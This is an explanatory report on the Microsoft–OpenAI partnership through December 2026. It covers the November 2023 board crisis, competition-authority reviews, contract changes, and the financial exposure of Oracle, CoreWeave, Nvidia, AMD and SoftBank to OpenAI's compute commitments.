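Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments (Prior 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That is about twice the total Microsoft had put into OpenAI by the end of 2025, so most of it must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's own investment returning to it and more on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

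Microsoft counted OpenAI's cloud spending as ordinary revenue but recorded its share of OpenAI's losses outside operating income. Its losses on the investment were $1.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and $4.8 billion in 2025, according to its annual report for 2026. Microsoft also publishes adjusted profits, which exclude gains and losses on the investment but include what it earns by selling to OpenAI. Anyone who looked only at the adjusted profit for 2025 would have missed that year's loss on the investment.

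### The crisis of November 2023

At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

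On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, the lab's largest investor, had less than an hour's notice. Its shares fell by nearly 2% that day.

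On Saturday 18 November, OpenAI's executives and investors pressed the directors to change their minds. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication between Altman and the directors, not because of wrongdoing or the company's finances or safety practices. That weekend the board also asked Anthropic about a merger, but the companies did not merge.

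On Sunday 19 November, Altman went back to OpenAI's office to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's shares closed at a record high that day.

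Early on the morning of Tuesday 21 November, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, confirmed that the company would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Soon after 10 p.m., OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

OpenAI announced the deal after 1 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, D'Angelo would stay, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join. The changes took effect a week later. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

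### Why Microsoft had leverage and was still exposed

Microsoft could not vote on Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI depended on it for compute and for money it had promised but not yet paid. Microsoft's licence also let it keep selling the existing models and have a new team build on them. FTC staff quote an interview from that week in which Nadella said that "If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", Microsoft would still have the rights, people, computers and data to carry on the work.

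Microsoft's job offer mattered because it made the employees' threat to resign believable. Someone who resigned alone would have had to find a new employer and give up very valuable OpenAI shares. With the offer, hundreds of people could leave together and continue working with much the same technology, and the directors would have kept full legal control of a lab with almost no staff.

Microsoft also had a lot to lose, because it had built its Copilot assistants and the new version of its Bing search engine on OpenAI's models. The licence protected its access to existing models, but it needed OpenAI's researchers to make the next ones, and they could have gone to Google or Anthropic instead. Hiring them all would have been expensive and would have ruined the company Microsoft had just spent billions on, so Altman's return to OpenAI suited Microsoft better than carrying out its offer to hire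 them.

The Information reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend. OpenAI's models kept running, but businesses that relied on them could not know who would be maintaining them a month later.

The CMA studied both companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events without driving them. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors after the dismissal and dealt mainly with Altman and his colleagues. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and those views were not decisive. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave much of the credit to the executives and staff who organised the letter.

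### Did investors overrule a safety-minded board?

On one reading of the crisis, financial pressure forced a board that was doing its job to back down. OpenAI had set up its structure so that a nonprofit could put its mission ahead of investors' profits. The directors used their main power by firing Altman, and had to give way within five days. Most of those who pressed them to do so had money at stake. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading that deal, wanted Altman back.

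Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Toner also gave examples of what the board had meant by a lack of candour, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

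Critics of the board argue that it failed to justify an extraordinary decision. It gave the public and the staff no examples to support it while examples might still have made a difference. Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The directors had evidence against Altman when they dismissed him. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But he had relied heavily on material from Murati, and he changed sides three days after the dismissal.

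OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which makes them hard to check.

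The critics better explain why the board lost so quickly. The board asked hundreds of employees to accept its main complaint, which was about honesty, without seeing any evidence. If it had shown them that Altman misled directors about safety, some might have supported it. But that might not have been enough, because the employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft would still have needed the people who built its models. The episode therefore does not show whether investors would also defeat a board with a clear and well-documented safety reason.

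The crisis exposed a weakness in OpenAI's structure. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not keep the lab going without the staff, compute and money that other people controlled. A board that wants to act against investors' wishes needs a plan for replacing at least some of these, and OpenAI's directors do not seem to have had one.

### What competition authorities made of the partnership

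In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the partnership the same month, because Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive suggested Microsoft might have gained control of the company.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor with "material influence" can affect a company's policy, one with "de facto control" can decide it in practice, and one with a controlling interest has full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first gains influence or moves up a level, but normally only within four months of the deal becoming known.

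Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was too late to review that influence. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs to its business. The CMA redacted the details from its published decision.

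A sign of Microsoft's power came in the first half of 2023, when OpenAI asked it about working with a company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also raised money from new investors, made a deal to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices and sold its own service to Microsoft's business customers. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI get new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not want to supply it. This helped OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre company whose first funders included SoftBank and Oracle.

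In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control, so it had no power to review the partnership. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that digital rights campaigners criticised the decision.

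The CMA spent 15 months on the case, but its decision relied heavily on changes the companies made in the last few weeks. The same decision would have been harder to reach a year earlier, when OpenAI still had to get nearly all its compute from Microsoft. The result shows that a supplier can gain a great deal of power over a lab without triggering a merger review, if it builds that power through contracts that regulators do not challenge at the time.

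The FTC staff study, published in January 2025, compared Microsoft's arrangement with two others. The agency had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff took the amounts in this table from press reports and company announcements.

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
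| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff thought labs might accept longer spending commitments than they wanted because the same company was offering them money and scarce chips. Exclusive contracts could then make it hard for the labs to leave.

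FTC staff found that the cloud companies' rights to influence the labs varied a good deal, as did their use of those rights. Some of the companies had recognised that a cloud partner might one day buy its lab outright. The partnerships also gave cloud companies information that an ordinary supplier would not have. At least one could see how much its partner was selling directly to customers, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own models could compete. Staff removed the names, so outsiders cannot tell which company this was.

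Two of the agency's five commissioners objected to part of the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing what staff had learned about the contracts but called the chapter on possible harms speculation. He pointed out that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. His criticism of the predictions about competition is fair, but it does not affect the evidence about the contracts' terms.

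### How Microsoft reduced its reliance on OpenAI

Microsoft began to build alternatives to OpenAI soon after the crisis. In March 2024 it bought some of the assets of Inflection AI, the start-up behind the Pi chatbot, and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run a new AI division. By early 2026 the division's models were producing images in Bing and PowerPoint, and Microsoft told investors that it was also preparing one of the models to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. These tasks are narrower than the ones OpenAI's best models do.

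In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Claude, from OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, for harder work in parts of Copilot. Two months later, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes the addition of Claude as a way for Microsoft to avoid relying only on OpenAI. If OpenAI had another crisis, Microsoft could now move some Copilot users to Claude.

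Microsoft also rewrote its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, and it needed Microsoft's agreement quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from SoftBank depended on completing the change.

The companies announced their deal on 28 October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), it received about 27% of the new corporation, worth about $135 billion. That valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's stake was then worth more than the $92 billion it could reportedly have earned under the old cap.

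The new contract also stopped OpenAI's board from ending Microsoft's licence by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any such claim, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel agreed. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or sooner if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft gained the right to develop AGI itself or with another partner.

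In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also sell some products through other clouds, release certain open-weight models and serve US national security customers on any cloud.

Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investment in the 2026 financial year, mostly because of an accounting effect of the restructuring. In a hypothetical example, an investor owns 32.5% of a company with $10 billion of net assets, a share of $3.25 billion. If new investors put in $20 billion and the first investor's stake falls to 27%, its share rises to $8.1 billion, because the company now has $30 billion of net assets. The first investor records a gain of nearly $5 billion, although nobody has paid it anything. An investor can therefore report a large gain on a lab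 even if the lab has not earned any money.

Azure was still the only cloud on which OpenAI could sell access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use them. Quartz (2026) cites a report that Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over their February 2026 cloud deal because it thought the deal might violate its exclusive rights.

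Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence (Microsoft, 2026), and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, which Index.vn puts at 20%, but the total is now capped and the payments end in 2030.

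| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products covered to 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Where OpenAI gets compute | Microsoft only | Any supplier, with $250 billion more promised to Azure | Any supplier, with Microsoft as main cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI sells its models | Azure only | API on Azure; some other products on any cloud | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
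| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until a panel confirms AGI | Share of revenue to 2030, up to a limit |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue | Share of revenue | None |
| Microsoft's financial interest | Profits up to a cap | About 27% of the shares, no cap | Shares, no cap |

### The partnership in December 2026

Microsoft has less control over OpenAI than it did in 2023 but earns far more from it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The average for the previous four quarters was about $6 billion. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. OpenAI also makes up a large part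 of Microsoft's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned.

Microsoft's precautions have mostly protected its service and its access to technology. Some Copilot users can use Claude instead of OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's licence lets it keep using those models until 2032 even if the two companies fall out. Neither arrangement would replace OpenAI's spending on Azure. At the end of June 2026 OpenAI, which is still making heavy losses, owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for services it had already received, about a quarter of Microsoft's annual revenue from OpenAI.

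Microsoft could survive even a complete failure by OpenAI. The $11.7 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI by the end of 2025 is less than 9% of its $133.7 billion profit for the 2026 financial year, and its other businesses bring in nearly nine tenths of its revenue. But it would have to find other customers for the computing capacity OpenAI now rents. Microsoft does not disclose its profit on sales to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot work out how much it would lose if those sales stopped.

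## Suppliers that depend on OpenAI's contracts, 2025 to 2026

Some newer suppliers would be less able than Microsoft to absorb the loss of OpenAI's business. During 2025 OpenAI promised to buy so much compute that its contracts made up a large part of the future revenue that Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave expected. Both borrowed heavily to build the capacity, and OpenAI will need far more revenue or investment than it has now to pay them.

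### How a contract becomes expected revenue

When a lab signs a compute commitment, the supplier adds the value of the contract to its backlog but reports revenue only as it delivers the capacity. A contract for $10 billion a year over five years therefore adds $50 billion to the backlog on the day of signing, even if the supplier has yet to build the data centre and the lab has yet to pay anything.

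CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the company expected to earn 36% of its $98.8 billion backlog in the two years after March 2026, and about a quarter only after four years. CoreWeave also has to deliver on time, and in November 2025 it announced delays caused by another company's late handover of data centres.

Outsiders often struggle to find out how much of a backlog comes from one customer. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that accounting rules make a company name its investments but let it group its customers together. In June 2025 Oracle announced a contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 financial year, without naming the customer. Press reports soon identified the customer as OpenAI.

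### Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave

Oracle, best known for database software, has become one of the main builders of data centres for AI. In September 2025 it reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year, and its shares rose 36% in a day. Investors then learned that one contract with OpenAI was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. If the backlog included the whole contract, OpenAI accounted for about two thirds of the total.

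The credit rating agency Moody's pointed to several risks in Oracle's new contracts within days, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025), but did not change Oracle's rating. By December, Oracle's shares had lost all of September's jump. An analyst quoted by LexisNexis said the OpenAI contract gave Oracle "unprecedented single customer revenue exposure".

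OpenAI's share of the backlog has since fallen, mainly because Oracle signed other customers. The rating agency S&P estimated in July 2026 that OpenAI made up about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, PPC Land reports. That is about $319 billion, so OpenAI still owed Oracle about as much as it had promised the year before. Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion by the end of August 2026.

Almost none of this dependence is visible yet in Oracle's sales. No customer accounted for as much as 10% of its revenue in the year to May 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of its annual report. Oracle's total revenue that year was about $67 billion, and the OpenAI contract would bring in an average of $60 billion a year.

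It would also cost OpenAI more each year than the company now earns. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that investors had been citing.

Microsoft's backlog grew in much the same way. After OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services, the backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about 45% of the total, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Microsoft's shares fell by about 10% the next day, partly because of that figure.

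CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's AI chips and went public in March 2025, is much smaller than either company. By that November, OpenAI had promised it up to $22.4 billion in three contracts, when its backlog was $55.6 billion, Business Wire reports. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its largest customer accounted for no more than 35% of the backlog at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier. Meta has now promised CoreWeave more than OpenAI has.

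| Supplier | OpenAI's share when it first worried investors | Most recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About two thirds of $455 billion (September 2025) | About half of $638 billion (July 2026) |
| Microsoft | About 45% of $625 billion (January 2026) | About 41% of $678 billion (June 2026), if the amount OpenAI owes has not changed |
| CoreWeave | Up to 40% of $55.6 billion (November 2025) | Up to 17% of $132.5 billion (November 2026), if OpenAI has signed no new contracts |

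CoreWeave still depends on very few customers, and two that it does not name brought in 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft was its largest customer for years and reportedly used some of the capacity it rented from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI. If OpenAI ran into trouble, CoreWeave could therefore lose business even from contracts with other companies.

### What Nvidia and AMD offered

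Nvidia makes most of the chips that labs use to train and run their models. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt, so OpenAI would receive the money just as it needed to pay for chips.

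Nvidia and OpenAI never turned the letter into a binding contract for the full $100 billion. The plan had reportedly stalled by the end of January 2026, and in February Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

The doubts about Nvidia's money quickly spread to Oracle. On 2 February Oracle posted on X that the Nvidia deal had "zero impact on our financial relationship with OpenAI" and that it was confident OpenAI could pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle's shares rose about 2% that day before falling, and that they had lost more than half their value since September. Oracle meant to reassure investors, but its post also reminded them that its income depended on OpenAI's ability to raise money from others.

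In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it buys more chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

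Nvidia planned to buy a stake in OpenAI, while AMD offered OpenAI rights to AMD shares. AMD's offer works like a discount that grows if AMD does well. US accounting rules treat it as a discount, so AMD has to subtract the value of the share rights from its reported revenue. Nvidia records an investment in OpenAI as an asset and reports its chip sales in full, so its accounts don't show what it gave up to win the order, as AMD's do.

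In a similar but smaller deal, CoreWeave had given OpenAI $350 million of its own shares in March 2025, when the two signed their first contract.

### A circular deal in the accounts

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab that investors value at $500 billion, and receives 2% of the shares. The lab spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's products, which cost $3 billion to make and should last five years. A year later the lab's value halves and it stops buying. Leaving out tax, the two companies would record the following:

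| Event | Chip maker | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash down $10 billion; shares in the lab up $10 billion | Cash up $10 billion; shareholders' equity up $10 billion |
| Purchase of chips | Cash up $10 billion; stock of chips down $3 billion; revenue of $10 billion and gross profit of $7 billion | Cash down $10 billion; equipment up $10 billion |
| First year of use | No entry | Depreciation of $2 billion; equipment falls to $8 billion |
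| Lab's value halves | Shares in the lab written down to $5 billion; loss of $5 billion | No entry |
| Lab stops buying | Revenue $10 billion lower than the year before; gross profit $7 billion lower | No new equipment; depreciation of $2 billion a year continues |

After the first two steps the chip maker has as much cash as before but has reported $7 billion of profit. It has in effect swapped chips that cost $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. Even when the shares fall to $5 billion, it is still $2 billion ahead. If the lab failed completely, the chip maker would lose only the $3 billion it spent making the chips.

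The lost orders would hurt the chip maker's shareholders more than the $5 billion write-down. If investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, the $7 billion of profit from those orders accounts for $140 billion of its market value, which is 28 times the write-down.

A circular deal can speed up a decline as well as a boom. When the lab's value halves, it records no loss, but it has a harder time raising money. To raise another $10 billion, it would have to sell about 4% of its shares instead of 2%. A lab that relies on new investment to pay its suppliers could then have to cut its orders, which would lower the suppliers' share prices and make them less able to invest in the lab.

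The sale is still real, because the lab receives chips and can earn money with them. If the lab's customers pay enough to cover its next order, the chip maker no longer has to fund its own sales. The deal becomes dangerous when investors treat the chip maker's first $10 billion of revenue from the lab as a sign that the lab can afford another $10 billion of chips.

### How a missed payment would spread

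A supplier still has to pay most of its costs when its customer stops paying. Suppose a cloud company expects $10 billion a year from a lab. It pays $3 billion in rent for data centres, $4 billion to its lenders, and $1 billion for power and staff, which leaves $2 billion. If the lab stops paying, the company can save most of the $1 billion but still owes the other $7 billion. If it finds a new customer at the same price, it loses only a few months' income. If it has to halve its price, it earns $5 billion a year, spends $8 billion, and falls $3 billion short each year.

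By May 2026 Oracle had signed about $260 billion of data-centre leases, according to Euronext, and had debts of $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. PPC Land reports that S&P's main concern was whether OpenAI could meet its obligations.

One more cut to Oracle's credit rating would turn its bonds into junk bonds. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold few or no junk bonds, so some would have to sell, and Oracle would pay more to borrow. S&P could cut the rating before OpenAI missed a payment, if it came to think that OpenAI might miss one.

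The owners of Oracle's data centres would be affected next. They usually borrow to build and rely on Oracle's rent to repay the loans. If Oracle tried to renegotiate its leases, the owners could default, and banks and investment funds would lose money on buildings designed for a single purpose. Lenders are aware of this risk. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle said that the developer had chosen a different partner.

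Shareholders would probably lose money first, because share prices react to bad news immediately and lenders have first claim on a company's assets. Oracle's shareholders have already paid part of the cost of its expansion. Oracle (2026) reports that it sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter to August 2026, which reduced existing owners' share of the company. It still spent $5 billion more cash than its business generated.

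CoreWeave is less able to absorb losses. In March 2026 it had about $24.9 billion of debt and $4.8 billion of shareholders' equity. In the third quarter its interest expense was $846 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The company has warned that private customers may be more likely to become insolvent, and a filing excerpted in *Wiki/Primary documents* gives OpenAI as the example.

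Suppliers have started to pass some of the risk back to their customers. In June 2026 Oracle attributed most of the recent growth in its backlog to contracts in which the customer pays in advance or supplies its own chips. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle spent $28.45 billion on data centres and equipment in one quarter, but customers' advance payments reduced its own outlay to $17.97 billion. A customer that has paid in advance is also much less likely to abandon the contract. However, these terms apply to newer contracts, and most of what OpenAI owes Oracle comes from the older one.

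Oracle could also rent OpenAI's capacity to someone else. In the same quarter, customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and it renewed or resold capacity for 20% more than under earlier contracts, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. This is good evidence that Oracle could replace a small customer, but much weaker evidence that it could replace OpenAI, whose own demand helps keep those prices high. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to take 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle, three times what CoreWeave had in operation in June 2026. If OpenAI gave up all of that capacity at once, prices would fall even if other labs wanted more compute.

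### Warnings from the IMF and the Bank of England

Public authorities worry about these contracts mainly because of the debt behind them. If a technology company funds a data centre from its profits and the project fails, only its shareholders lose money, but if it borrowed, the loss can reach banks, insurers and pension funds.

In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England judged that share prices of AI companies looked stretched, and that closer ties between those companies and lenders would make a sharp fall more harmful. It cited estimates that companies would spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years and raise about half of it from outside, mostly by borrowing.

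In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast global growth of 3.3% for the year. It estimated that growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower if AI companies' share prices fell moderately and borrowing became harder. That would be a noticeable slowdown but not a global recession. A larger fall in share prices would do more damage, partly because American households now own so many shares that they would probably spend less.

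These institutions' warnings are more useful for identifying who would be hurt if prices fell than for predicting when that will happen, which the institutions don't claim to know. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a sudden correction, and anyone who sold then missed large gains over the following year.

### The dispute over a government backstop

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started an argument about who should carry this risk at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She said OpenAI wanted banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips, and described a government "backstop", or guarantee, that would make the financing possible.

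A guarantee would lower OpenAI's costs because the government would repay lenders if the borrower failed. On a $10 billion loan, cutting the interest rate from 9% to 5% would save $400 million a year. Taxpayers would carry the risk of default, while OpenAI's shareholders would keep any profits.

Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had confused her point. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions.

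In a letter to the White House on 27 October, however, OpenAI had proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the equipment in them. It also suggested grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry. Altman said OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. Unlike with a guarantee, the government pays a known amount towards construction with a tax credit, whether or not the borrower later fails. But both would move part of the cost of the expansion to taxpayers.

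Sacks's argument is strong for users, since most people could switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini. It is weaker for suppliers, because another lab could take over OpenAI's customers without taking over its contract with Oracle, and Oracle would still owe its lenders. A government that had promised not to rescue a lab might then face pressure to rescue the companies that had lent to the lab's suppliers.

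### The fall in AI shares, October to December 2026

The most serious fall in AI shares since these contracts were signed began in October 2026. CoreWeave lost more than 40% of its value that month as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5%. The Next Web reported that this left the index about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

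Reuters attributed the fall of 5 November to investors' doubts that companies could finance their plans and that AI spending would pay off. It also cited fears that the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, would slow the construction of data centres. The lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue, published in early October, probably added to the worry about suppliers because it made OpenAI's promises look larger compared with its income. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the fall.

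CoreWeave's results on 10 November calmed some of the fears. Its quarterly revenue was $3.66 billion, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier and slightly above analysts' expectations, and its shares rose more than 7% after the market closed. Nine days later Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest sale of new shares by any AI lab. So investors were still willing to fund a lab even while they sold shares in its suppliers. But the recovery did not last, and after another drop on 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November level.

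### The reply that demand is real

People who think the AI boom is a bubble often compare it with the telephone networks of the late 1990s, where much of the capacity went unused for years. Suppliers reply that customers use AI chips as soon as they are installed. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said that they had almost nothing left to sell in the near term and that several customers wanted every chip the company brought online. CoreWeave had raised prices by about 25% in July.

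CoreWeave also said that older chips rented for at least as much as they had years before. This counters a common criticism, made by the investor Michael Burry among others, that AI companies overstate their profits by assuming chips will last too long. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but its rising revenue and Oracle's resale prices support the claim.

OpenAI's sales have also grown quickly. Altman said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. It has since more than doubled, to about $50 billion. If revenue doubled again in each of the next two years, it would reach $200 billion, and OpenAI could afford to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year.

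The reply convincingly answers the claim that nobody needs the chips, but it does not settle whether OpenAI can pay for all the capacity it has ordered. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which is roughly 90 cents from investors or savings for every dollar its customers pay. Part of the demand that suppliers report therefore depends on investors continuing to fund OpenAI. Internet use kept growing each year after 2001, but the equipment maker Lucent still lost more than half its revenue.

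Oracle's position depends on whether OpenAI's revenue grows fast enough to pay for the capacity it has contracted and, if not, whether other customers would take that capacity. The largest payments have not begun. Oracle expected its contract for more than $30 billion a year to start producing revenue in the financial year that begins in June 2027, but it has to sign leases and order equipment well before then.

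## SoftBank's borrowing to invest in OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

SoftBank borrowed to buy shares in OpenAI, whereas Oracle and CoreWeave borrowed to build data centres for it. SoftBank invested $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, more cash than any other outside investor has put into a single frontier lab. To pay for this, it sold some of its other investments, borrowed against several more, and took out a loan whose terms depend on OpenAI's value. SoftBank also backs data centres that OpenAI has agreed to rent.

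### What SoftBank owns

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024 and had put in $34.6 billion by the end of 2025, including $22.5 billion that December. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three payments of $10 billion, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank made all three on time.

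SoftBank holds its OpenAI shares through its Vision Fund 2. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, directly owns 17% of that fund, according to *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*, so he personally shares in any gain or loss on OpenAI.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so SoftBank estimates their value every three months and counts any change as profit or loss. At the end of September 2026, the day before its last payment, SoftBank valued the $54.6 billion it had invested by then at $99.6 billion, a gain of $45.0 billion, according to a Japanese news site's report on the company's half-year results (日本時事新聞, *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失*, 2026).

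More than half of this gain appeared in the first three months of 2026. It had been $19.8 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and SoftBank marked up its older shares to match. SoftBank was one of the largest buyers in that round, so it helped set the price that produced its own gain. Amazon and Nvidia also invested in the round, which makes the valuation more credible, although both sell to OpenAI and so had their own reasons to want it to grow.

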